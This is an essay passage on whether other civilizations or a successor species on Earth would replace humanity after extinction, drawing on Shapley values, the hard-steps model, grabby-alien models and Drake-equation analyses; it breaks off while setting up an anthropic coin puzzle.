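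If the others would do half as much good per galaxy, our counterfactual value in the 100-galaxy example is 68. Our Shapley value is the average of 100 and 68, which is 84. The others get the remaining 16, even though they never enter the region.

### Which number to use

Sempere thinks we should use Shapley values to make decisions as well. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* agrees, at least where people are cooperating, and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" there. Sempere gives the example of twenty people who could each do ten units of good alone, or could all join a project worth 100 that fails if anyone is missing. Each person would have a counterfactual impact of 100 by joining, and so might join. But the Shapley value of joining is only five each, so people who maximized Shapley values would work alone and produce a total of 200 units.

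But suppose the twenty have already joined the project, and one of them leaves because producing 10 units alone is more than a 5-unit share of the project. The project then fails, and the world gets 10 units instead of 100. The twenty need to coordinate. If they can talk, they can compare 100 with 200 and agree to work separately, without dividing up any credit. If they can't, each has to predict what the others will do and act on that.

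Parfit had already made both halves of this point about simple shares of a total. Suppose four people are needed to save a hundred miners, and one of the four could instead save fifty people alone elsewhere. Each rescuer's share of the miners saved is 25, so someone going by shares would leave to save the fifty, and fifty more people would die than if they had stayed. Now suppose five people are available when four are enough, and one of them could instead save ten people elsewhere. If all five save the miners, each has a share of 20, so someone going by shares would stay, and the ten would die even though the miners didn't need a fifth rescuer. Parfit gets the right answer in both cases by comparing what would happen to everyone under each choice. The shares of 25 and 20 are also the Shapley values of the joint rescues, leaving out the rescues elsewhere.

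A defender of Shapley values could reply that the calculation should include what each person could do elsewhere. It can, but we would first have to work out the best thing for every possible group to do. One of those groups is everyone, so we would already know who should go where before we calculated anyone's Shapley value.

We could make the same mistake with civilizations. Suppose the other civilization is certain to fill the region if we don't, and we can use our resources either to secure our survival or to do ten units of good for people alive today. Leaving aside everything outside the region, if we went by our Shapley value of 50, we would secure our survival, for a total of 100 units. But helping people today would give a total of 110.

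It would be a disaster if both civilizations reasoned this way and relied on each other, because they would do ten units of good apiece and the region would stay empty. But the counterfactual value of our survival is zero only if the other civilization will be there. If the chance of that is *r*, our survival is worth 100(1 − *r*), which is more than ten unless *r* is above 90%. A civilization should therefore neglect its survival only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will be there, and it can't be that sure if it thinks the other is likely to neglect its own. This argument treats the two choices as independent, which an evidential decision theorist would question if the civilizations think alike.

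So decisions should be based on the counterfactual value of whoever is deciding. If the two civilizations could decide jointly, they should use the value of the pair, which is 100. Sempere notes that the Shapley value and the counterfactual value are the same when there is only one agent.

It is less clear that the Shapley value is right for credit, because it depends on how we count the participants. Sempere illustrates this with an invented vaccination program in India, where a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

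The differences can be even larger with civilizations. The table shows our counterfactual and Shapley values for a region we could fill with 100 units of good.

| Who else could fill the region | Our counterfactual value | Our Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| One other civilization | 0 | 50 |
| Nine others, any of which could do it alone | 0 | 10 |
| Nine others, which could do it only together | 0 | 90 |
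| One other, which would fight us and leave 60 units | −40 | 30 |

If nine allied planets could fill the region only by working together, the Shapley value gives us 50 units of credit when we count them as one civilization and 90 when we count them as nine, even though the alliance is the same. Our counterfactual value is zero either way. In the war, our counterfactual value is negative because our presence makes things worse, yet the Shapley value gives us 30 units of credit.

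Praise and blame don't have to add up to a fixed total. In this they differ from a payment for filling the region, which two civilizations might fairly split evenly. Parfit points out that the two men who shot the same victim don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would. Likewise, if two civilizations died out through their own carelessness, each with good reason to think it was alone, each would deserve the full blame.

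## Whether another species on Earth would take our place

If another animal species on Earth built a civilization after we died out, it would start from the same planet and could settle nearly every galaxy that we could have. So if we ignore civilizations from elsewhere, the displaced share is roughly the chance that such a successor appears, reduced slightly for its late start.

### How long Earth will stay habitable

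The Sun is slowly brightening, and plants and animals will die out long before it becomes a red giant in about five billion years. As the climate warms, rainwater breaks down rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. This limits the warming, but it may eventually leave plants with too little carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. If warming speeds up this process only slightly, enough carbon dioxide will remain for plants, and they will die later from the heat.

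Most published estimates give land plants about another billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that complex life on land could last nearly twice as long. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) added seafloor weathering and random swings in volcanic activity to the same model, and found that 1.86 billion years was still plausible and more than a billion very likely. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model and got between 1.35 and 1.87 billion years, depending on how weathering responds to heat and how little carbon dioxide plants can live on.

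Animals may have less time, because they need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) projects that oxygen will fall below a tenth of its present level in 1.05 billion years, give or take 160 million. Open fires would stop burning before then. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that fires need about 88% of today's oxygen and that people need at least 53–59% to live somewhere permanently. The decline may come later, though, because oxygen falls in Ozaki and Reinhard's model partly when plants run short of carbon dioxide, which the newer climate studies expect to happen later or not at all. A billion years is a reasonable round figure for the time a successor would have.

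### Which animals would be left

The table gives rough starting points for evolution after different catastrophes, and the time our own ancestors took from similar ones.

| Catastrophe | Likely survivors | Time our ancestors took from there |
|---|---|---|
| A virus that infects only humans | Chimpanzees and other apes | 5–6 million years |
| A virus that also kills the other apes | Monkeys | 25–30 million years |
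| An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, or an equally severe nuclear winter | Small mammals and birds | 66 million years |
| A disaster that kills every vertebrate on land | Fish, insects, octopuses | Nearly 400 million years |
| An impact that leaves only bacteria | Bacteria | About 2 billion years or more |

At the same pace, only the bacteria would run out of time. Disasters might even speed up evolution, since mass extinctions open niches for new kinds of animals. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* makes this claim in its title. A hostile AI system doesn't fit in the table, because it might leave most animals alive but would be very unlikely to let any of them take over the planet.

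The survivors would need more than intelligence to take our place. Mills and colleagues point out that crows use tools, that wolves and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, and that octopuses became intelligent although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. But octopuses can't light fires underwater, and they live only a few years and mostly alone, so they have little chance to teach their young.

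A successor would also need materials. We have dug up many of the richest ores and much of the coal that is easy to reach. Our ruins would be a good source of metal for a while, but rust and erosion would scatter most of it over millions of years. A species that appeared after ten million years might have to smelt with charcoal, while one that appeared after 100 million years would probably find some new deposits. Nobody knows whether an industrial society can get started without fossil fuels. If it can, poor resources would delay a successor, but it would have plenty of time.

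### A wait of 5.5 million years

A commenter in an online debate among effective altruists took the average wait for a new technological species to be about 5.5 million years, the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If such a species is equally likely to appear in any year, the chance that none appears in a time *T* is e^(−*T*/*β*), where *β* is the average wait. On these assumptions, a successor looks almost certain, because the chance that none appears in a billion years is about 10⁻⁷⁹.

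The result depends almost entirely on *β*:

| Average wait | Chance of a successor in 1 billion years | In 1.86 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 100 million years | 99.995% | Practically 100% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 84% |
| 10 billion years | 9.5% | 17% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 1.8% |

The figure of 5.5 million years is questionable for two reasons. First, it is the time taken by the one lineage that we know succeeded. Chimpanzees have had the same 5.5 million years and haven't built anything comparable. Second, the gap depends on which of our relatives are still alive. If Neanderthals had survived, our closest living relatives would have separated from us roughly half a million years ago, and the same method would give a chance of no successor of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, but the extinction of the Neanderthals can't have made us that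 much harder to replace.

The assumption also fits badly with the rest of Earth's history. Oxygen has been near its present level for about 400 million years. If animals had produced a technological species every 5.5 million years on average over that time, we would be about the 73rd. If the figure holds only once apes exist, it applies only to disasters that apes survive.

Even someone who finds the short wait convincing should put the chance of no successor far above 10⁻⁷⁹. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the average wait is 5.5 million years and a 10% chance that it is ten billion. The chance of no successor is then about 9%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the average wait is ten billion years. The commenter also accepted that the true chance must be higher than 10⁻⁷⁹ because the model might be wrong.

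The appearance of one technological species in 400 million years is weak evidence that the average wait is a few hundred million years. Even if such species were extremely rare, we would see exactly one in our past, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter made an influential argument on this point in 1983. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years in all. These times are surprisingly close, given that evolution on planets and fusion inside stars seem largely unrelated.

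Carter asked how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a remarkable coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, nearly every planet runs out of time, and the few that do produce intelligence probably produce it late. Observers can exist only on those few planets, so they should expect to find that they evolved late.

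In Carter's model, intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each with an expected wait much longer than the planet's habitable life. The chance that a single step with expected wait *β* happens within a time *t* is about *t*/*β*. The chance that *n* equally hard steps all happen in the right order within that time is about (*t*/*β*)ⁿ/*n*!, where *n*! is the number of possible orders. With four steps that each take 100 billion years on average, a planet that stays habitable for five billion years has about one chance in four million of completing them all.

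The steps tend to be evenly spaced on the lucky planets. Step *m* of *n* falls on average at *m*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable lifetime (Watson 2025, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*). So we can estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the time passed by the time left. This would give about one step if the Earth had another five billion years, as Carter assumed. It gives four or five steps if one billion years remain, and two or three if 1.86 billion remain.

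In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) asked instead how hard four steps are: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming that the average wait for each step was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the time bacteria take to divide and 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these estimates using when each step happened, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all four had happened in time.

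The update lowered, from 18% to 0.03%, the probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Afterwards, 89% of the probability was on chances below one in 10²⁴, low enough that we should expect no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

The dates are strong evidence against very short waits, but they fit an average wait of a trillion years as well as one of a trillion trillion. The result therefore depends heavily on the longest average wait we consider. In a version with three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap the average wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet has better than a 10% chance, and they thought that cap unreasonably strict. A second, independent origin of one of the steps would be better evidence that the step was easy. Multicellular life, for instance, seems to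 have arisen more than 40 times.

Most of the steps needed for a successor to evolve on Earth have already happened. Life may hardly ever begin, and complex cells may hardly ever evolve, but a pandemic that killed every human would leave billions of living things made of complex cells. So even if we are alone in the observable universe, another species on Earth could soon take our place. The chance of that depends on how hard it is for the surviving animals to evolve into a technological species.

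### Whether the last step was hard

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that humans appeared late because the Earth wasn't suitable for us earlier. Oxygen didn't settle at a level humans can live with until about 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals also couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen, and photosynthesis may not have been able to evolve until the oceans cooled.

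They also explain why a step might seem to have happened only once even if it wasn't unlikely. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures only 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did something similar. It has three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. Alternatively, the first species to take a step may have kept others from taking it. Humans may have done this by taking over the niche for intelligent toolmakers, perhaps driving the Neanderthals to extinction.

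If humans are holding other species back, a successor would have a better chance once we were gone. But this can only explain why no other technological species has appeared in the short time since humans spread. It doesn't explain why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before that, when there was enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues answer that an earlier industrial civilization might have left traces too faint for us to recognize. That is possible, but it gives us no reason to think there was one.

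Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested whether accounting for the late rise of oxygen would support the view that intelligent life is common. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made short waits more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligent life less than one chance in 10¹². Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have disproved, by looking for oxygen on other Earth-like planets. Their account predicts that oxygen will be common there. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that their criticism also weakens Hanson's model of expanding aliens.

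Watson accepts that the Earth caused long delays but still argues that there were hard steps. If the periods after some steps when the next step was impossible add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of them, because nothing obvious stopped a technological species from appearing at any time in the last 500 million years. That makes a successor less likely, since it would have to take that step again.

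In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) also place one of the two hardest steps late in our evolutionary history. They argue that these steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to evolve together. A species that took our place would inherit the genetic code but would have to develop language itself. This is a conjecture about why language might be hard to evolve, and they don't estimate how long it would take. Other researchers think language developed gradually under natural selection, much as eyes did, and eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times.

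We can get a rough estimate by applying Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method to the last step alone. Suppose a technological species could have appeared at any time in the last 400 million years, and that Earth has another billion. In units of a billion years, each possible average wait *β* then gets a weight proportional to

*e^(−0.4/β)* / [*β*(1 − *e^(−1.4/β)*)]

The numerator and the first *β* in the denominator give the likelihood of waiting 0.4 billion years. The bracketed subtraction corrects for our having to appear within the full 1.4 billion years. If we treat all orders of magnitude of the average wait as equally likely beforehand, up to a cap of ten billion years, the chance of a successor is about 60%. It falls to 42% with a cap of 100 billion years, and to 12% with the cap of 10¹⁹ years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used.

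Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, follow Daniel Whitmire in rejecting the correction. They argue that we should ask how likely our existence was before it happened, just as we judge a coin by how likely its run of heads was before anyone tossed it. If we drop the correction and treat the Earth as a typical planet, the chance of a successor is between 71% and 74% under all three caps. Baak and Snoek's own limit is much weaker. It requires only an expected 0.051 civilizations in the whole observable universe, which has some 2 × 10²² stars, so the chance on any particular planet could be almost zero.

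### The cost of waiting

A successor species could reach fewer galaxies than we can. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies. Measured in today's distances, it extends about 16.5 billion light-years from us, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year per year. A sphere's volume shrinks by about three times the percentage that its radius does, so we lose about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies each year, or between three and four galaxies.

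| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 0.18% | 36 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 360 million |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 3.3 billion |

A delay of ten million years therefore loses about as much as a 0.18% chance that no successor ever comes. This loss is small, but it is so much larger than the 10⁻⁷⁹ that the latter can be ignored. Even if a successor were certain to arrive in ten million years and do as much good per galaxy as we would, our survival would still gain 36 million galaxies. The loss would be larger if civilizations from elsewhere reached some of the galaxies first during the delay.

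William MacAskill, another philosopher at Oxford, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that extinction would remain a pressing concern even with a 90% chance of a successor. If a successor took 100 million years and used its galaxies as well as we would, we should expect it to recover 90% of 98.2%, or about 88%, of what we would have had. Our survival would add the remaining 12%. By Bostrom's reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then still be worth a delay of over a million years.

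A 90% chance is also higher than any of the estimates for the last step. Under the estimates between 12% and 74%, our survival would have at least a quarter, and possibly nearly nine-tenths, of the value it would have if no successor could evolve.

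## Whether civilizations from elsewhere would fill our region of space

An expanding civilization, meaning one that settles space at high speed and keeps what it settles, could also arrive from elsewhere and fill our galaxies. How much of our region such civilizations would take depends on how many there are, when they set out and how fast they travel.

### From the number of civilizations to the displaced share

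Researchers' models of how civilizations fill space all work in much the same way. Planets form at some rate, and a tiny fraction of them eventually produce an expanding civilization. Each civilization spreads in every direction at a set speed and keeps every galaxy it reaches first. The displaced share is the fraction of our descendants' galaxies that others would have taken if we were absent. To find it, we run the model with Earth and note which galaxies our descendants get, then run it again without Earth and count how many of those galaxies other civilizations take.

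For a simple estimate, we can assume that every civilization sets out today at 80% of the speed of light. Finnveden calculates that the farthest galaxies we could reach at that speed are now about 10 billion light-years away. The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, so a civilization at a random place in it has about a 1% chance of being able to reach any given galaxy in our region. If there are 100 other civilizations, the average number that can reach each galaxy, *X*, is about 1.

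The chance that nobody else can reach a given galaxy is *e^(−X)*, so this is also the part of our region that would stay empty forever without us. We would get all of it, plus every galaxy that others could reach but that we are closest to. Together these make up (1 − *e^(−X)*)/*X* of the region, which gives a displaced share of

*q = 1 − X/(e^X − 1)*

| Other expanding civilizations in the observable universe, on average | Part of our region we would get | Displaced share (*q*) | Part that only we would ever settle |
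|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.95% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Practically 100% | Practically 0% |

The more expanding civilizations the observable universe contains, the less our descendants would add to it, and nearly all of the drop happens between ten civilizations and a thousand. With fewer than ten, others would fill little of our region if we didn't. If there were just one other, our descendants would still add 99% of what they would add to an empty universe. With more than a thousand, we would get little space, and others would have filled practically all of it anyway.

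Real civilizations would set out at different times, and earlier ones could reach more space. Finnveden calculates that a civilization that set out five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much space as we can, and one setting out ten billion years from now could reach only 15% as much.

Finnveden's simulation takes this into account. It covers a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light-years, which holds about 400 billion galaxies. That is too many to track easily, so the simulation represents them with about 100,000 random points. It runs from the Big Bang to 60 billion years later, when planets have almost stopped forming. A planet that produces a civilization takes about as long to do so as Earth did, give or take a few billion years. Probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and stop every 300 million years to speed up again, because they would otherwise slow to 56% within ten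 billion years.

If there is one expanding civilization for every 2.6 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach, or about 30 million galaxies. That share is an average of about eight of the roughly 1,600 simulated points in our region per run, though Finnveden ran the main version of the simulation 500 times. Other civilizations would eventually reach almost all of those 30 million galaxies, so our survival would hardly change how many were inhabited, though it would affect who lived there.

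Finnveden also considers a universe where life is rare, with one civilization for every 10³⁰ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so only about one in 100 million regions of that size would contain a civilization. We could then settle everything within our reach, and it would almost certainly stay empty if we didn't.

The absence of other civilizations in our galaxy rules out the highest estimates of how common spacefaring civilizations are. Finnveden estimates that a civilization from any of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have reached the Milky Way by now. If one planet in 2.6 × 10¹⁶ produces such a civilization, the chance that none would have arrived yet is about 51%. If these civilizations were ten times as common, the chance would be 0.1%.

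In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping reaches a similar result with a model that has only three parameters: how often expansions begin, how fast they spread and when the earliest could have started. At a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe would be full by today if an expansion had ever begun in about one galaxy in a million. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, because a civilization that travels ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume. At either speed, it would take only about ten times as many civilizations to fill 99.9% of the universe. These models therefore set a rough upper limit on the number of expanding civilizations, but no lower limit.

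How fast civilizations spread matters less than these figures suggest. Faster civilizations would take more of our region, but they could also have reached us from farther away, so their absence here implies that there are fewer of them. Finnveden finds that the two effects cancel out if probes keep regaining their speed along the way.

### Hanson's deadline

Robin Hanson and three coauthors think we live in a crowded universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early.

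The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but about 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it is much more likely to appear on planets that stay habitable for longer. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. We should therefore expect nearly all intelligent life to appear around small, long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even with three steps and a 15-billion-year limit on habitability, we would be among the earliest 10%.

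They explain this by proposing a deadline. If expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", fill the universe within the next few billion years, nobody can evolve on an untouched planet after that. Anyone who sees an empty sky would therefore have to live early, no matter how long small stars keep shining.

The model has three parameters, each estimated from something we can observe. The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth. How often expanding civilizations arise comes from today's date, assuming we appeared at a typical time for a civilization that might soon start to expand. Their expansion speed comes from the fact that we don't see any. Slow ones would show up as patches in the sky much larger than the full moon. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, we probably wouldn't see them, because most of those close enough to see would already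 have arrived here and kept us from evolving.

On these estimates, expanding civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

Hanson and colleagues' model implies a displaced share close to 100%, though they don't calculate one. At the density of galaxies they assume, even a territory of 30 million galaxies has a radius of only about 1.5 billion light-years. Neighbors who stopped at our border only because we were there could easily cross that distance if we weren't. Our survival would then make almost no difference to how much of the universe ended up inhabited, and would mainly affect who lived there and when.

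Much of this argument depends on whether planets around small stars can support intelligent life. If they can't, most of those far-future civilizations will never exist, and it isn't so surprising that we appeared when we did. Such planets may lose their atmospheres to flares, or always keep the same side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues answer that the puzzle remains unless we exclude nearly all small stars, and that life might do well on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter less. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on kinds of life that nobody has seen. The puzzle also depends on the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues reject.

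The estimate of speed is easier to doubt, because it assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions that assumption and argues that the empty sky doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes might be subtle, in which case aliens could be traveling more slowly, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders in the sky. The deadline would still explain our early date, because it requires only that we would notice if we were inside somebody's territory.

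The model is also deliberately crude. Its civilizations all spread at the same speed and never stop, die out or leave gaps. It mostly leaves out the recent acceleration of the universe's expansion, which eventually puts distant neighbors out of reach. This omission matters little if neighbors are as close as the model implies, but a great deal if they are ten times as far apart.

### Whether anyone else is out there

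Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there may well be no other civilizations. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where all the aliens were. There are so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply a galaxy full of civilizations.

People usually make this argument with the Drake equation. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect. Sandberg and colleagues object to using a single best guess for each factor. In their example, nine unknown factors could each be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. With these values, the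 chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

The real uncertainty is much larger, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins with a distribution centered on one origin of life per suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their model gives an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. They find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32%.

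They then account for our not having found anyone. A fruitless search of a thousand stars raises the 38% only to 39%, since the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. The fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 85%.

Baak and Snoek reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same equation. When they run Sandberg and colleagues' model, they get a 26% chance, instead of 38%, that the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below one. Because at least one civilization exists, they then discard every combination of factors that would have made even one too unlikely, which lowers the chance to 2.4%.

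The other 97.6% is the share of the remaining combinations in which the expected number of civilizations, counting ours, is more than one. It is not the chance that another civilization exists. Baak and Snoek put that chance at 42% if the expected number is one and 92.5% if it is four.

The main disagreement is about whether our own existence is evidence that life is common. Baak and Snoek treat it as evidence, as they do life on Earth, but Sandberg and colleagues don't. More astronomy can't settle this, because both sides accept that we exist and that we know of nobody else.

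Baak and Snoek also differ from Finnveden in the evidence they use about aliens. They leave out the fact that we see none, which counts against civilizations being very common, and suggest combining it with their limit in future work. Finnveden had already combined similar considerations. If our existence favors a universe where civilizations are common, and the empty galaxy rules out those where they are very common, most of the probability falls on frequencies just below the level at which another civilization would have reached us. This reasoning gives the figure of one in 2.6 × 10¹⁶ planets, and averaging over frequencies close to it gives the displaced share of 0.64.

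The 85% and 97.6% figures don't directly measure whether anyone would replace us, because both papers count civilizations that we could detect now. That includes a civilization that broadcasts for a thousand years and dies out without taking any galaxies. It leaves out one that starts to expand in three billion years, even though that civilization may take many. Even if Baak and Snoek are right, there may be very few others. If there is one other in the observable universe and it expands at 80% of the speed of light, the displaced share is about 0.5%. We can therefore expect our galaxies to stay empty without us even if we think we probably aren't alone.

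### If nobody can travel that far

All of these models assume that someone can cross the space between galaxies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that this is physically feasible, but nobody has built a probe that can reach even the nearest star. One reader commenting on *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), a Centauri Dreams article about Kipping's paper, objects that we don't know whether any machine could survive such journeys and keep copying itself without accumulating errors. Another asks what anyone would gain from sending a one-way probe.

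Doubt about the returns from expansion is a weak reason to expect an empty universe. It would have to deter every civilization, and every group within each one, for billions of years, since a single exception could fill millions of galaxies. A physical limit would be a stronger reason because it would stop all of them.

If nobody can leave their own solar system, aliens can't replace us, so the displaced share from elsewhere is zero. But our descendants can't settle the stars either, so Bostrom's vast numbers, which assume that they do, no longer apply. If we died out, the only loss would be what our descendants could have done in this solar system, and only another species or some other successor from Earth could make up for it.

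Civilizations might instead be able to travel between stars but not between galaxies. Our replacement would then have to come from the Milky Way or one of the few dozen small galaxies near it. Most estimates that Sandberg and colleagues cite put the time to settle a whole galaxy at around ten million years, yet nobody seems to have settled the Milky Way in more than ten billion. A replacement might therefore take a very long time to appear. But the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, and if no one arrived from other galaxies, life here would have all that time to produce another civilization. A civilization that arose late could use the stars that were still burning, though stars like the Sun would be long gone.

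In that case there would also be no deadline, and Hanson's puzzle about why we appeared so early would need another explanation. If we really are surprisingly early, that is some evidence that civilizations can cross between galaxies.

### What finding life would change

Tabarrok would take even single-celled life on a nearby planet as a reason to expect more replacements. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that we find no life, for a different reason, and writes of Mars that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit".

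The worry comes from Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, one or more obstacles that stop nearly every planet from producing a civilization visible across the universe. If life hardly ever begins, we have already passed the hardest part. But if we found that life had begun independently on Mars, its origin couldn't be so hard, and some later obstacle must stop nearly all life from producing such a civilization. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) summarizes Bostrom's point that the filter would then probably still be ahead of us.

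Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this reasoning with Bayesian statistics. They considered three probabilities: that a suitable planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilization like ours, and that such a civilization becomes visible everywhere. The observable universe may have 10²² suitable planets, and none seems to have produced a civilization that visible, so the product of the three probabilities must be tiny. They then asked how finding simple life on one planet would change our estimate of the third probability, which is also a guide to our own prospects.

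Whether finding life elsewhere is good or bad news depends on what we believed beforehand. Verendel and Häggström first treated the three chances as independent and gave equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. Finding simple life then lowered the chance of reaching the final stage, and finding another civilization like ours lowered it much more. The same happened when they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But when they assumed that all three chances were equal, finding life was good news, because a universe that easily produces microbes would then also easily produce advanced civilizations.

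Verendel and Häggström consider this last assumption too extreme, and it is, because the chemistry that starts life has little in common with the politics that might end a civilization. Still, the chances could be partly linked, and they show that the reversal still occurs when a little of the first assumption is mixed in, which lets the three chances differ. Bostrom's conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the empty sky and a Martian microbe alone.

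Sandberg and colleagues find that we can learn little about our future from the empty sky while we understand the origin of life so poorly. When they took into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, their median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets where life begins fell by a factor of about 10³⁷, while their median estimate of a civilization's lifetime stayed at about a million years. We know so little about how life begins that its rarity could explain nearly all of the emptiness. If we discovered that life had begun independently a second time, we would have more reason to suspect that later steps are hard to get through, both those we have already taken, such as complex cells and human intelligence, and those still ahead of us.

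If life turned out to be common, the effect on our value over replacement would depend on why. If the whole path is easier than we thought, there would be more expanding civilizations and the displaced share would rise, as Tabarrok expects. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it would stop our potential replacements too, so the displaced share would stay low, as would our own chance of ever settling the galaxies. Improving that chance by one percentage point would then be worth more than in a crowded universe, because hardly anyone else would get through. This wouldn't hold if nobody could overcome the obstacle, as with a physical limit on travel, because then we couldn't settle the galaxies either.

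The same applies to the lights Tabarrok imagines on a planet orbiting the nearest star. In Hanson and colleagues' model, more than ten million quiet civilizations must arise for each one that expands for us to expect even one other civilization to be active in our galaxy today, assuming quiet ones last a million years. Finding one so close would therefore suggest that civilizations are common but almost never spread. That civilization might still settle our region of space after we were gone, but we couldn't count on billions of others to do so.

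The best-known recent candidates for life elsewhere don't yet give much reason to change these estimates. In April 2025 a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported possible signs of dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. On Earth this gas comes mostly from marine microbes. Other astronomers reanalyzed the data and found no convincing evidence of the gas, and chemists have shown that it can form without life.

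The Martian candidate is a rock that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024. It has small spots containing iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth, and in September 2025 NASA described the spots as a potential biosignature. Chemical reactions without life might also have made them, and the sample is still on Mars. Even if scientists found fossil microbes in it, they would still have to show that Martian life began separately, because meteorites could have carried living cells from one planet to the other.

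## How theories of evidence and choice change the estimate

Researchers who largely agree about stars, planets and probes can still reach very different estimates of the displaced share, some near zero and others near one. They disagree over how our own existence should affect our estimate of how common civilizations are, and over whether we should choose as though we were also choosing for everyone who reasons exactly as we do.

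### What our existence tells us

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a sealed room if it lands heads, or ten people in ten identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room, knowing the setup but not how the coin landed. How likely is tails?

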